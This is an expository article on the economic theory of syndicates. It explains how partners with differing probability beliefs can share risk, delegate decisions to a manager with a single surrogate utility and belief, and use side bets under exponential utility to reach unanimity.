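# Delegating decisions between agents with different beliefs: when everyone can agree, and which utility functions that requires

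## The problem: one decision, several probability assessments

A group or a single person may delegate a decision to an agent whose probabilities for the relevant facts differ from those of the people who will bear the result. This problem in decision theory and the economics of risk arises for investment syndicates, boards of directors, and oil companies that bid jointly for a lease. Economists have studied it since the 1960s as the theory of syndicates, where a syndicate is a group that makes a common choice under uncertainty and divides the payoff among its members. Philosophers and statisticians came to it by asking when one person should adopt another's opinion.

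Two partners, Anna and Ben, can put the partnership's money into a venture. Success brings in $100,000 and failure costs $80,000. Anna thinks the probability of success is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.4. If they split the result equally, Anna expects to gain $32,000 and Ben expects to lose $4,000. They must accept or refuse together, and they would like one manager to decide on this venture and others like it.

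### States, acts and contracts

A state is a full description of the uncertain facts, and here there are two, success and failure. An act assigns a payoff to each state. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars from here on. Acceptance pays 100 in success and −80 in failure, and refusal pays 0 in both. A person's belief is her probability distribution over the states. In the standard theory of choice, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, each person ranks acts by subjective expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each payoff by her own probability for that state and adds the results.

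The curvature of the utility function u shows how much a person dislikes risk. Risk tolerance, −u′/u″, measures this in units of money. To avoid a small fair gamble, a person would pay roughly its variance divided by twice their risk tolerance, so someone with a tolerance of 100 would pay about 0.5 to avoid a coin toss for plus or minus 10. Much of the theory concerns utilities whose risk tolerance is linear in wealth w, with the form bw + a. This class is called linear risk tolerance, or HARA (for "hyperbolic absolute risk aversion"), and the slope b is called cautiousness. Exponential utility has b = 0, so tolerance is the same at every level of wealth. Logarithmic utility has b = 1, so (with a = 0) tolerance is 100 at a wealth of 100 and 200 at a wealth of 200. Square-root utility has b = 2. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, recall that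 when beliefs agree, a group whose members all have the same cautiousness should share every risk in constant proportions after fixed side payments. Such a group can also rank risks without first settling who gets how much. Two exponential partners with tolerances of 100 and 300, for example, would take a quarter and three quarters of every risk.

A sharing rule is the contract that fixes each member's part of the group payoff. It may depend on the payoff alone, as an equal split does, or on the state as well. A side bet is the part of the rule that moves money between members according to the state alone. Suppose Anna and Ben both have exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 100, and they add a side bet to their equal split. Ben pays Anna 30 if the venture would succeed, and Anna pays Ben 50 if it would fail. The table gives each partner's receipts and the certain sum each would accept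 in exchange for them.

| Arrangement | Anna: success, failure | Ben: success, failure | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, no side bet | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept, equal split | 50, −40 | 50, −40 | 24.4 | −12.9 |
| Refuse, side bet only | 30, −50 | −30, 50 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Accept, equal split and side bet | 80, −90 | 20, 10 | 16.1 | 13.9 |

Ben vetoes the venture without the side bet but wants it once the bet is in place, even though his beliefs have not changed. The bet leaves him poorer if the venture succeeds and richer if it fails, so he now values an extra dollar in success more. The reverse is true for Anna. When choosing among further ventures that they split equally, Anna now acts as if the probability of success were 0.64, and Ben as if it were 0.60. A slightly larger bet would close the gap.

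For the bet to work, Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that the same event becomes public knowledge whatever the group decides, and that no member can influence the outcome. If the partners refuse the venture and nobody learns how it would have gone, the bet can't be settled. The partners must also set enforceable stakes before any results come in.

An arrangement is Pareto-efficient if no alternative makes one member better off without making another worse off, with each member judging by their own beliefs. Efficient contracts maximise a sum of the members' expected utilities, each multiplied by a welfare weight. It follows that in every state, the product of a member's welfare weight, probability for that state and marginal utility must be the same for all members, a condition most of the theory uses. Otherwise, moving a dollar in that state from a member with a lower product to one with a higher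 product would raise the sum.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by the share, so the condition makes each member's share of the total in a state proportional to weight times probability. With equal beliefs and weights of 2 and 1, the partners hold two thirds and one third in every state. With equal weights and the beliefs above, Anna holds two thirds of the total in success (0.8 against 0.4) and a quarter in failure (0.2 against 0.6). Under an efficient contract, risk-averse people who disagree will therefore bet with each other even when the partnership itself faces no risk, which they would have no reason to do if they agreed.

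### Three things that "can delegate" may mean

In the weakest sense, a single utility function and a single belief, together called a surrogate, reproduce the group's choices under an agreed sharing rule, so a manager given both can decide for the group. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, derived a surrogate for a special case, with explicit formulae for combining the members' attitudes and probabilities. The second sense is unanimity over acts, meaning that every member ranks all available acts in the same order under the agreed sharing rule, so nobody objects to the manager's choice. In the third sense, a principal, the person who hands over the decision, expects to do better by deferring to the agent than by choosing alone. This sense requires neither a group nor a shared payoff.

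A surrogate can exist without unanimity. Suppose Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility, equal welfare weights and a joint wealth of 200, which they share by the efficient rule just described. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) works through a case of this kind with a continuum of states and finds that the group acts like one person with logarithmic utility and a belief that averages the members' beliefs. Here the average is 0.6. The venture would turn 200 into 300 or 120, and a logarithmic investor with a belief of 0.6 narrowly accepts it. Ben would receive 66.7 in success and 150 in failure if the group refuses, and 100 and 90 if it accepts, so at his own probability of 0.4 he prefers refusal. The contract gives him a fixed fraction of the total in each state. Under logarithmic utility, this only adds a constant to his utility in that state, so he still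 ranks acts by his own probability. He will therefore dislike some of the manager's decisions even though the contract is efficient. A surrogate does not always exist. When Amershi and Stoeckenius give the second member a square-root utility, no single utility and belief reproduce the choices that their sharing rule implies.

Deference comes apart from both. Suppose that Ben considers the venture for his own account and counts only expected money. At 0.4 it is worth −8 to him, so he would refuse. An engineer who starts from the same 0.4 can run a test that passes 90 per cent of the ventures that would succeed and 20 per cent of those that would fail, and she will accept only after a pass. Ben's expected gain from leaving the decision to her is 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 80, or 26.4. By the time she decides, her probability is either 0.75 or about 0.08, and never his 0.4. Whenever she accepts,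 Ben, who has not seen the result, would by his own probabilities have refused. There is no unanimity at that moment, and he is still glad to have delegated. (When deference of this sort pays in every decision, the principal's attitude to the agent amounts to what philosophers call total trust.)

Anna and Ben, if both have exponential utility, can also use a side bet to reach agreement about the partnership's ventures, even though neither thinks the other has special knowledge. If Ben then let Anna make a decision that affected only his own money, she would accept at 0.8 and he would expect to lose 8.

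### Why shares of the payoff cannot do it alone

Suppose the members' shares depend only on the group payoff, and every act is possible. Then two expected-utility maximisers who rank all acts the same way must have the same beliefs.

A share z(x) of the payoff x gives a member the utility u(z(x)), which is the same function of x in every state. Her ranking of the group's acts is therefore an ordinary ranking by expected utility, and Savage's theorem applies. As Karni (2008) states the theorem in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, such a ranking determines the utility function up to a positive linear transformation and, given that function, a unique probability. Two members with identical rankings therefore have identical probabilities.

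Suppose an act pays the partnership the same in both states, and the partners are offered a change that adds a small gain in success and a small loss in failure. Each member's marginal utility for the group's money is equal in the two states, so it cancels, and a member accepts the change if the ratio of gain to loss exceeds her odds against success. Those odds are 0.25 for Anna and 1.5 for Ben, so Anna would accept a gain of 1 against a loss of 1, but Ben would not. Neither their risk tolerances nor the way the contract divides the money affects this, provided that both shares rise smoothly with the payoff.

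Karni's main criticism of the theorem is that the probability is unique only under the convention that utility does not vary with the state. Dropping that convention offers a way out of the problem. One can then divide the utility in each state by any positive number, multiply the probability of that state by the same number, rescale, and get exactly the same choices. For example, multiplying Anna's probabilities of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure by 0.5 and 3 gives 0.4 and 0.6, which are Ben's. A person with Ben's beliefs, whose utility is twice Anna's in success and a third of hers in failure, would therefore always choose as Anna does. A share that depends on the state can have this effect, because it makes a member's utility for the group's money vary with the state. It does not always work, as the example of the logarithmic partners shows, and it works best with exponential utility.

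The same freedom makes beliefs hard to infer from behaviour. Karni mentions an insurer who correctly describes a client's current preferences but splits them wrongly into probabilities and utilities. When new information arrives, the insurer may mispredict the client's new preferences and offer a policy that the client will accept but that creates the wrong incentives.

Partners can also avoid the baseline result, with or without side bets, if they face only a restricted set of decisions. The venture breaks even in expected money at a success probability of 80/180, about 0.44, which falls between the partners' beliefs. If failure had cost only 20, the break-even point would have been 0.17 and both would have accepted. If success had paid 20 and failure had cost 100, it would have been 0.83 and both would have refused. Partners who meet only ventures of these two kinds can delegate freely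 and may never find out that they disagree. The remaining case is the engineer's, where the agent knows more than the principal and the difference in belief is the reason for delegating.

### Different information and different priors

The example so far has taken the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 as given, but their source matters a good deal. Perhaps Anna has read a survey that Ben has not, and Ben has talked to a customer. Suppose both started at even odds, Anna's evidence multiplied her odds by 4, Ben's multiplied his by 2/3, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given the state. Once they share what they know, both hold odds of 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73, and they can write a contract as people with a common belief do.

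Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that Anna and Ben may not even need to exchange their evidence to agree. If two people have the same prior (the probabilities they held before receiving any private information), and their current probabilities for an event E are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof starts from the smallest event C that is common knowledge between them. Anna's possible states of information divide C into pieces. Her probability for E is common knowledge, so it is the same on every piece and therefore equals the prior probability of E given C. Ben's probability equals the same quantity, because he has the same prior and C is the same event for both.

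Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. The disagreement can persist because the second person thinks the first may not know the second's probability.

His other illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one announcement isn't enough to reveal what the other saw, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They revise their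 figures and announce them again until the figures are equal.

How much this helps depends on whether the two people share a prior. Aumann credits John Harsanyi with the view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does, since people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Savage's theory doesn't require this. Its axioms constrain each person separately, so two people can satisfy all of them and still have different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but he thought this evidence inconclusive because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four unstated assumptions in the proof of Aumann's theorem, including that the shared prior is common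 knowledge and that each person updates by conditioning on what she learns.

If Ben suspects that Anna's 0.8 comes from a survey he has not seen, he should ask for the survey before he bets against her. If she cannot share it, he has some reason to let her decide. If they have gone through everything together and she is still at 0.8 and he at 0.4, more talk will not help, and they are left with contracts and limits on what the manager may decide. When Pratt and Zeckhauser turn to differing beliefs, they assume this last situation, in which nothing that one member says or does changes what another believes.

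## When a group with different beliefs acts like one person

Partners who still disagree after discussing everything may want a manager who chooses as a single investor would. Wilson (1968), in *The Theory of Syndicates*, asked when such a group can give the manager one utility function and one probability distribution, the pair called a surrogate above. He hoped surrogates would help people design company charters and financial instruments and delegate decisions to professional managers, but warned that his treatment captured only a small part of the complexity of real cases. Earlier models had often simplified the problem by assuming a shared utility function, as in the theory of teams and in Madansky's study of members with different probabilities.

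A group does not automatically have a ranking of acts to hand over. When a suitable division of the payoff makes one act better than another for everybody, Amershi and Stoeckenius require any group ranking to place that act higher. For many other pairs, the better act depends on how the members would divide the payoff. In the theory, the members therefore settle their welfare weights before they know which acts will be on offer, and use one sharing rule for every act. That rule gives a complete ranking. Amershi and Stoeckenius compare the surrogate to a rational dictator who can decide for the group without ever choosing inefficiently. There may be several such dictators, each with a different ranking.

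### Borch's condition

Member i has a utility function uᵢ, a welfare weight λᵢ, and a belief with density fᵢ(s) over the states s. (With finitely many states, fᵢ(s) is a probability.) When the group's payoff is x and the state is s, she receives zᵢ(x, s), and the members' shares add up to x. We assume for now that all members are risk-averse and agree on which states are possible.

Expected utility adds up contributions from separate states, and the shares have to add up to x in each state separately. Maximising the weighted sum of expected utilities therefore splits into one small problem of division for each state and payoff:

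maximise Σ λᵢ fᵢ(s) uᵢ(zᵢ), subject to Σ zᵢ = x.

The solution is the efficiency condition from the first section, which Karl Borch derived in 1962:

λᵢ fᵢ(s) uᵢ′(zᵢ(x, s)) = m(x, s) for every member i.

The common value m is what one more dollar in state s is worth when the group's payoff is x. A member's weight and belief enter the condition only as a product, so doubling her weight has the same effect on the contract as doubling her density in every state. The condition doesn't include the act, so one sharing rule can serve for every act.

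Let M(x, s) be the value of the sum at the best division. If x rises by a dollar, the members' shares rise by a dollar in total. Each member's part adds to the sum at the rate m, so M also rises at the rate m. The group ranks acts by the total of M over the states, using each act's payoff in each state. Wilson called M the group's evaluation measure.

### How risk tolerance divides risk and influence

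Suppose that x rises while the state stays fixed. For each dollar that member i gains, her marginal utility falls by the proportion 1/Tᵢ, where Tᵢ is her risk tolerance at her current share. Her marginal utility therefore falls by (∂zᵢ/∂x)/Tᵢ for each dollar that the group gains. Borch's condition requires this proportional fall to be the same for everyone. Calling it 1/T gives

∂zᵢ/∂x = Tᵢ/T.

The marginal shares add up to one, so T is the sum of the members' tolerances. It is also the group's risk tolerance, because 1/T is the rate at which m falls. The group is therefore more willing to take risks than any member, and each member bears extra risk in proportion to her tolerance. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, derived both rules for members who agree on the probabilities but may also care about what the others receive.

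These rules still hold when beliefs differ, and the same calculation shows how much each member's beliefs count. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, later published as *Whom Should We Believe?* (2007), compared two states with the same x. If member i thinks the second state is 1 per cent more likely than the first, and the others think the two equally likely, the group should treat the second as more likely by Tᵢ/T of 1 per cent, where Tᵢ is her tolerance and T is the group's. If her tolerance is 300 and the group's is 400, that is 0.75 per cent.

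To see why, write Borch's condition in proportional changes. The change in member i's belief, minus the change in her share divided by Tᵢ, equals the change in m. Multiply by Tᵢ and add over the members. The changes in shares cancel, since the total x has not moved, and what remains is

proportional change in m = Σ (Tᵢ/T) × proportional change in fᵢ.

By the same equation, member i's side bet gives her an extra amount in the second state equal to Tᵢ times the difference between her proportional change and the group's. A member with almost no risk tolerance bets very little and barely affects the group's belief. Tᵢ/T is also her share of an extra dollar, so members who bear more of the risk have more influence on the group's belief.

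At the other extreme, suppose one member is risk-neutral, so her marginal utility is constant. Borch's condition then makes m proportional to her density, whatever the payoff, and the group therefore adopts her belief. She takes all the risk in the group's payoff, and the others hold only side bets with her.

When all members have the same beliefs, the probability density cancels out of Borch's condition, so each member's share depends on the state only through the group's total. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) presents this result, the mutuality principle, as a main message of the theory. The principle fails when members have different beliefs and make side bets.

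### The factoring test

A single investor with utility U and belief p values an extra dollar in state s at U′(x)p(s), and the group values it at m(x, s). Wilson showed that the group has a surrogate exactly when m factors in the same way:

m(x, s) = g(x) h(s).

If m factors and U is a utility function whose derivative is g, then M(x, s) equals h(s)U(x) plus a term that depends only on the state. That term is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Rescaling h to sum to one turns it into a belief, and this belief and U together reproduce all the group's choices.

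For the converse, suppose that some U and p reproduce the group's ranking of every act. Then summing M(x, s) over states ranks all acts the same way as summing U(x)p(s). This is possible only if M(x, s) equals U(x)p(s) times a positive number that is the same in every state, plus a constant that may differ between states. Differentiating with respect to x removes the constants, so m is a multiple of U′(x)p(s) and therefore factors.

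A practical way to apply the test is to give the group the same payoff x in two states, s and s′, and find the odds at which it would exchange a small gain in one for a small loss in the other. These odds are m(x, s)/m(x, s′). For a single investor, marginal utility cancels, so the odds are p(s)/p(s′) whatever the payoff. A group has a surrogate if its odds also stay the same when x changes, or equivalently, if its risk tolerance T is the same in every state.

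The test explains why, of the two pairs from Amershi and Stoeckenius mentioned in the first section, one has a surrogate and the other does not. In both, the state is a number between 0 and 1, the first member thinks every value equally likely (density 1), and the second thinks high values more likely (density 2s). Let both have logarithmic utility and equal weights. Borch's condition becomes

1/z₁ = 2s/z₂ = m,

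and its solution is z₁ = x/(1 + 2s), z₂ = 2sx/(1 + 2s) and m = (1 + 2s)/x. This m is the product of 2/x and 1/2 + s. The surrogate therefore has utility 2 ln x and a belief with density 1/2 + s, the average of the two members' densities. The first member gives the upper half of the interval a probability of 0.5, the second gives it 0.75, and the manager should use 0.625.

Now give the second member the utility √x instead. Borch's condition becomes 1/z₁ = s/√z₂, so z₂ = s²z₁². Solving for the first share gives

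z₁ = (−1 + √(1 + 4xs²))/(2s²), with m = 1/z₁.

This m does not factor. The table gives the odds at which each group would trade money in state s = 3/4 against money in state s = 1/4. The first member's own odds are 1, and the second member's are 3.

| Group payoff in both states | Two logarithmic members | One logarithmic, one square-root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 2.04 |
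| 100 | 1.67 | 2.63 |

When one member of a group has logarithmic utility and the other has square-root utility, the group's belief changes with its wealth. It is nearly the logarithmic member's belief when the group is poor and nearly the square-root member's when the group is very rich. The square-root member's risk tolerance is twice his share of the wealth, while the logarithmic member's equals hers. As the group grows richer, he therefore takes a larger part of each extra dollar, and his belief gains influence. A manager acting for the group would need a different belief at each level of wealth. Alternatively, as Gollier points out, the manager could keep a fixed belief and let the group's utility function vary with the state, even though no member's utility does.

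A weaker kind of aggregation is still possible. Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire (2018), in *Aggregation of heterogenous beliefs, asset pricing, and risk sharing*, start from a given equilibrium in complete asset markets and construct a single "market probability". If all investors held it, they would value assets at the margin as they do now, though the total wealth in the market may have to be scaled up or down. But this probability is built from one equilibrium, and a manager choosing among acts needs a belief that stays valid when the payoffs change.

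### The pooled belief when cautiousness is equal

The two logarithmic members pass the test because they have the same cautiousness, which is the slope b of risk tolerance as a function of wealth. Any group whose members have linear risk tolerance with the same b also passes, and the surrogate's belief has an explicit formula.

Let member i have tolerance bz + aᵢ at wealth z, with b positive. Her marginal utility is then (bz + aᵢ)^(−1/b), up to a constant that her welfare weight can absorb. Borch's condition gives

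bzᵢ + aᵢ = (λᵢ fᵢ(s)/m)^b.

Adding over the members, and writing A for the sum of the aᵢ, gives bx + A on the left and m^(−b) Σ (λᵢ fᵢ(s))^b on the right. Hence

m(x, s) = (bx + A)^(−1/b) × [Σ (λᵢ fᵢ(s))^b]^(1/b).

The first factor, which depends only on the payoff, is the surrogate's marginal utility. The surrogate has the same cautiousness b, and its tolerance is bx + A. The second factor depends only on the state, and rescaling it to sum to one gives the surrogate's belief.

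At b = 1 the formula is a linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of the beliefs in which the welfare weights serve as weights. As b approaches 0, utility becomes exponential and the limit is a logarithmic pool. To see which weights it uses, rescale each utility function so that marginal utility is 1 at zero wealth. The term for member i in the sum is then multiplied by aᵢ, and the bracket tends, after rescaling, to a weighted geometric average. Starting directly from the marginal utility e^(−z/aᵢ) confirms it, because Borch's condition then gives

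m(x, s) = e^(−x/A) × Π (λᵢ fᵢ(s))^(aᵢ/A).

Each λᵢ is now only a constant factor, so it disappears when the belief is rescaled. Under exponential utility, the group's belief therefore depends on the members' risk tolerances but not on how they divide the gains. Under logarithmic utility, a member who negotiates a larger weight also gets more influence on the group's belief.

Anna and Ben from the first section gave the venture success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, their pooled belief is 0.59 at b = 2, 0.60 at b = 1 and 0.61 at b = 1/2. If both have exponential utility with a tolerance of 100, it is 0.62. Their efficient contract then splits the payoff equally and adds a bet in which Ben pays Anna 34.7 if the venture would succeed and Anna pays Ben 54.9 if it would fail. The bet they tried earlier, 30 against 50, had slightly smaller stakes.

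The differences between these pools are small, but they can be larger when the members disagree more about one state than about another. Suppose Mrs Jones puts the chance of a flood at 4 per cent and her husband puts it at 2 per cent, while for an earthquake she says 8 per cent and he says 1 per cent. The geometric average is about 2.8 per cent for both risks. Gollier, whose example this adapts, showed that a couple whose risk tolerance rises with wealth should still use a larger probability for the earthquake. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, they should use 4.5 per cent for the earthquake and 3 per cent for the flood.

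The arithmetic average can mislead in the opposite direction. If the earthquake figures are 5 and 1, both risks average 3 per cent, but people with relative risk aversion above 1 (for the power utilities here, a cautiousness below 1) should give the earthquake less weight than the flood. At b = 1/2 the difference is about 10 per cent. Averaging the members' opinions in effect assumes logarithmic utility, which has a relative risk aversion of 1, but Gollier considers values above 1 plausible.

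A pooled probability can even lie outside the range of the members' own. For example, suppose there are three states and two exponential members with equal tolerances. One member assigns the states probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. They agree on the first state, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.47. Each has bet on the state she thinks more likely, so in each disputed state, more of the money goes to the member who values money there more. This makes an extra dollar in those states worth less to the group, relative to an extra dollar in the first. The manager who uses 0.47 is correctly following the contract, although neither member believes that number.

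### Where Wilson's theorem went wrong

The formula for equal cautiousness also gives a contract. In each state, bzᵢ + aᵢ is a fixed fraction of bx + A, so each member's share is a straight-line function of the payoff, with a slope and intercept that may differ from state to state.

A group whose members hold different beliefs has a surrogate if, in every state, the shares are linear in the payoff. Wilson also claimed the converse in his Theorem 6, but Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that such a group can have a surrogate even when the shares are not linear.

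The theorem is correct for two members. Between neighbouring states where their beliefs diverge, one member's density changes by a different proportion from the other's. The group's proportional change is the average of these two changes, weighted by the members' marginal shares. If the group has a surrogate, this average can't vary with the payoff. An average of two different fixed numbers stays constant only if its weights do, so the marginal shares are constant and each member's share is a straight-line function of the payoff.

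Linear shares restrict the members' utility functions. If member 1 takes the fraction w of each extra dollar, the members' risk tolerances must satisfy T₁/w = T₂/(1 − w) at every payoff. Differentiating with respect to the payoff shows that the two tolerances have the same slope at the members' current shares. The side bet changes those shares even when the total is fixed, so the slopes must be equal for many combinations of shares, which is possible only if both slopes are constant. Two people who disagree therefore have a surrogate only if both have linear risk tolerance with the same cautiousness, which is why the logarithmic and square-root pair failed.

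With three members, the weights in the average can move while the average itself stays put. In the counterexample by Amershi and Stoeckenius, the first two members have utility (1/2) ln x and densities 1 and 2s, and the third has utility 2√x and density 1/2 + s. All three welfare weights are 1. Let y be the joint share of the first two. They divide it as before, with the first taking y/(1 + 2s) and the second taking 2sy/(1 + 2s), so the marginal value of a dollar to either is (1/2 + s)/y. For the third member it is (1/2 + s)/√z₃. These are equal when z₃ = y², which means that

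y + y² = x and m(x, s) = (1/2 + s)/y.

Since y depends only on x, m factors. The surrogate has the belief 1/2 + s and the utility ln y + 2y, yet the shares are plainly not linear. Out of a payoff of 2 the third member receives 1, out of 6 he receives 4, and out of 12 he receives 9. (The 1981 draft of the paper misprints the first two shares at half their correct values, and with that error the three shares do not add up to x.)

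The example works because the first two members act as one person whose density is their pooled belief, 1/2 + s, and the third member has the same density. The enlarged group therefore behaves like two people who agree. Such a pair always has a surrogate, whatever their utility functions, because their common density factors out of Borch's condition. One can construct other counterexamples by taking any group of equal cautiousness, working out its pooled belief, and adding a person who holds that belief and has any risk-averse utility function.

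The order in which the members join then matters. The first two can issue a statement of their joint utility function and joint belief, which Amershi and Stoeckenius call a prospectus, and the third needs to know nothing else about them before he joins. If the second and third members meet first, they have no surrogate, because they differ in both beliefs and cautiousness. They would have to disclose both utility functions and both beliefs to recruit the first member, even though the three together will act as one person. If Wilson's theorem had been correct, a syndicate could form in any order, and each member could treat all the others as a single partner. The published correction calls such a syndicate arbitrarily decomposable, and linear contracts are necessary for syndicates of this kind.

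The non-linear example is also fragile. If the first member's welfare weight doubles, the first two members' beliefs pool to a density proportional to 1 + s, which no longer matches the third member's. The group's odds on the state 3/4 against the state 1/4 then rise from about 1.4 when it is poor to about 1.67 when it is rich, so it no longer has an exact surrogate. A manager who used odds of 1.5 throughout would seldom go far wrong in this case, but a partnership that wants an exact surrogate cannot rely on such a match between its members' beliefs.

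Partners who write a charter usually do not know what they will disagree about later. They need a surrogate for every set of beliefs they might come to hold, and this makes Wilson's linear contracts necessary. Suppose that all members but one hold the same belief. Those who agree act as one person, so the group reduces to a pair with different beliefs, and the argument for two members applies. The member who disagrees must have linear risk tolerance, with the same cautiousness as the rest of the group taken together. The cautiousness of the rest is the average of their individual values, weighted by risk tolerance. Any member could be the one who disagrees, so each member's cautiousness must equal such an average of the others'. The member with the highest value can satisfy this only if everyone else has that value too.

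Gollier reaches the same class of utility functions by examining how much each member influences the group's belief. This influence is independent of the group's wealth for every combination of probabilities only if all members have linear risk tolerance with the same slope. Because he requires independence for every combination, the three-member counterexample does not affect his result.

Linear contracts may be necessary even if a group has a surrogate for only some sets of beliefs. Wilson suggested to Amershi and Stoeckenius that it is enough for those sets to form a collection that is not negligibly thin, in a suitable mathematical sense. They found this intuitively correct but left it as a conjecture in their 1981 draft.

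## When every member endorses every choice: the case for exponential utility

A manager with a surrogate can choose consistently for the group, but the members may still object to her choices. Anna and Ben, the partners with logarithmic utility from the first section, share a joint wealth of 200 efficiently, but each still ranks the partnership's acts by their own beliefs. Anna puts the probability of success at 0.8, and Ben puts it at 0.4.

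The manager's belief is 0.6 if the welfare weights are equal and 0.7 if they are 3 to 1 in Anna's favour. Suppose a venture would turn the 200 into either 300 or 100. A logarithmic investor accepts it if the probability of success is above 0.63, so the manager refuses it under equal weights and accepts it under the 3 to 1 weights. By negotiating over who gets what, Anna and Ben have also decided which ventures they undertake. Anna wants this venture and Ben opposes it under both sets of weights, so one of them disagrees with the manager's choice in either case.

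For some purposes this doesn't matter. Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, notes that a single agent with a "consensus belief" may represent an economy of logarithmic investors. That agent only describes a market, so nobody needs to consent to its choices. Partners who hire a manager, however, usually want unanimity over acts. Christensen and Feltham (2003), in *Risk Sharing, Congruent Preferences, and Information in Partnerships*, apply the term "congruent preferences" to the information a partnership buys as well as to its acts.

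### How side bets cancel the disagreement

Member i's ranking of acts depends on the product of her belief and her utility, fᵢ(s) uᵢ(zᵢ(x, s)). Members rank all acts in the same order if their products differ only by a positive factor that is the same in every state and an added constant that can vary by state. With logarithmic utility, the product is fᵢ(s) ln x plus a constant for each state, so ln x is still weighted by each member's own belief.

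Let the members have exponential utility instead, uᵢ(w) = −e^(−w/aᵢ), where aᵢ is member i's risk tolerance and A is the sum of the tolerances. Borch's condition is then

λᵢ fᵢ(s) e^(−zᵢ/aᵢ)/aᵢ = m(x, s).

Taking logarithms and solving for the share gives

zᵢ = aᵢ ln fᵢ(s) − aᵢ ln m + aᵢ ln(λᵢ/aᵢ).

From the earlier formula for an exponential group, m is a constant times q(s) e^(−x/A), where q(s) = Π fⱼ(s)^(aⱼ/A) is the logarithmic pool before rescaling. Substituting this gives the contract:

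zᵢ(x, s) = (aᵢ/A) x + aᵢ ln(fᵢ(s)/q(s)) + cᵢ.

Each member receives a fixed fraction of the payoff, a side bet that depends only on the state, and a fixed payment cᵢ. The welfare weights affect only the fixed payments, which add up to zero. Aase notes that sharing rules from the exponential case correspond to reinsurance treaties in daily use.

Putting the contract into the product of belief and utility removes fᵢ(s):

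fᵢ(s) uᵢ(zᵢ) = −fᵢ(s) × e^(−x/A) × (q(s)/fᵢ(s)) × e^(−cᵢ/aᵢ) = −e^(−cᵢ/aᵢ) × q(s) e^(−x/A).

Only the constant e^(−cᵢ/aᵢ) differs between members, and it doesn't affect anyone's ranking. If Anna's probability for a state is higher than the pooled probability, the bet makes her richer in that state, and her marginal utility there falls by exactly enough to offset her higher probability. Every member and the surrogate now rank acts as a person with tolerance A and the pooled belief would.

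In this example, money is in units of $100,000 and each partner has a risk tolerance of 1. The partners are considering a venture that pays 2 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. As before, the pooled belief in success is about 0.62, and the side bet pays Anna 0.347 if the venture succeeds and costs her 0.549 if it fails. Neither partner makes a fixed payment.

| Arrangement | Anna: success, failure | Ben: success, failure | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben |
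|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, no bet | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept, half shares | 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 0.472 | −0.128 |
| Refuse, bet only | 0.347, −0.549 | −0.347, 0.549 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Accept, half shares and bet | 1.347, −1.049 | 0.653, 0.049 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Anna would have preferred half shares without the bet, but Ben would have vetoed them. With the bet in place, the venture raises the worth of Ben's position from 0.092 to 0.249, and he wants it as much as Anna does. If Anna thinks this arrangement is too generous to Ben, she can ask him for a fixed payment, which leaves both partners' rankings of the ventures unchanged.

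The bet can also make Anna reject a venture she would otherwise accept. If success paid 1 and failure cost 1.5, she would accept a half share without the bet, which is worth 0.096 to her. With the bet in place, she already stands to lose 0.549 if the venture fails, and both partners refuse.

If Ben's risk tolerance were 3 instead of 1, he would take three quarters of every payoff, and the manager would use a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.62.

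An investment problem that Aase takes from Wilson shows the extent of the bets. The partnership can borrow any amount at a fixed interest rate and put it in a fund, whose return each partner believes to be normally distributed. An investor with exponential utility does best to invest their tolerance times the expected return above the interest rate, divided by the variance. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, Anna expects a return of 15 per cent, Ben expects 7 per cent, and both put the standard deviation at 20 per cent. Alone, Anna would invest 2.5 and Ben 0.5. The pooled belief has a mean of 11 per cent and the same standard deviation, so the manager, with a tolerance of 2, invests 3.0, which is the sum of what Anna and Ben would invest alone.

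Half of that investment gives each partner an exposure of 1.5. Under the side bet, Ben pays Anna the fund's return less 11 per cent on a stake of 1.0, which raises her exposure to 2.5 and lowers his to 0.5, the amounts each would have chosen alone. If the manager invested 4.0 instead, Anna would be exposed to 3.0 and Ben to 1.0, and both would ask her to return to 3.0. The partners agree about the group's investment because the bet gives each of them the position they want.

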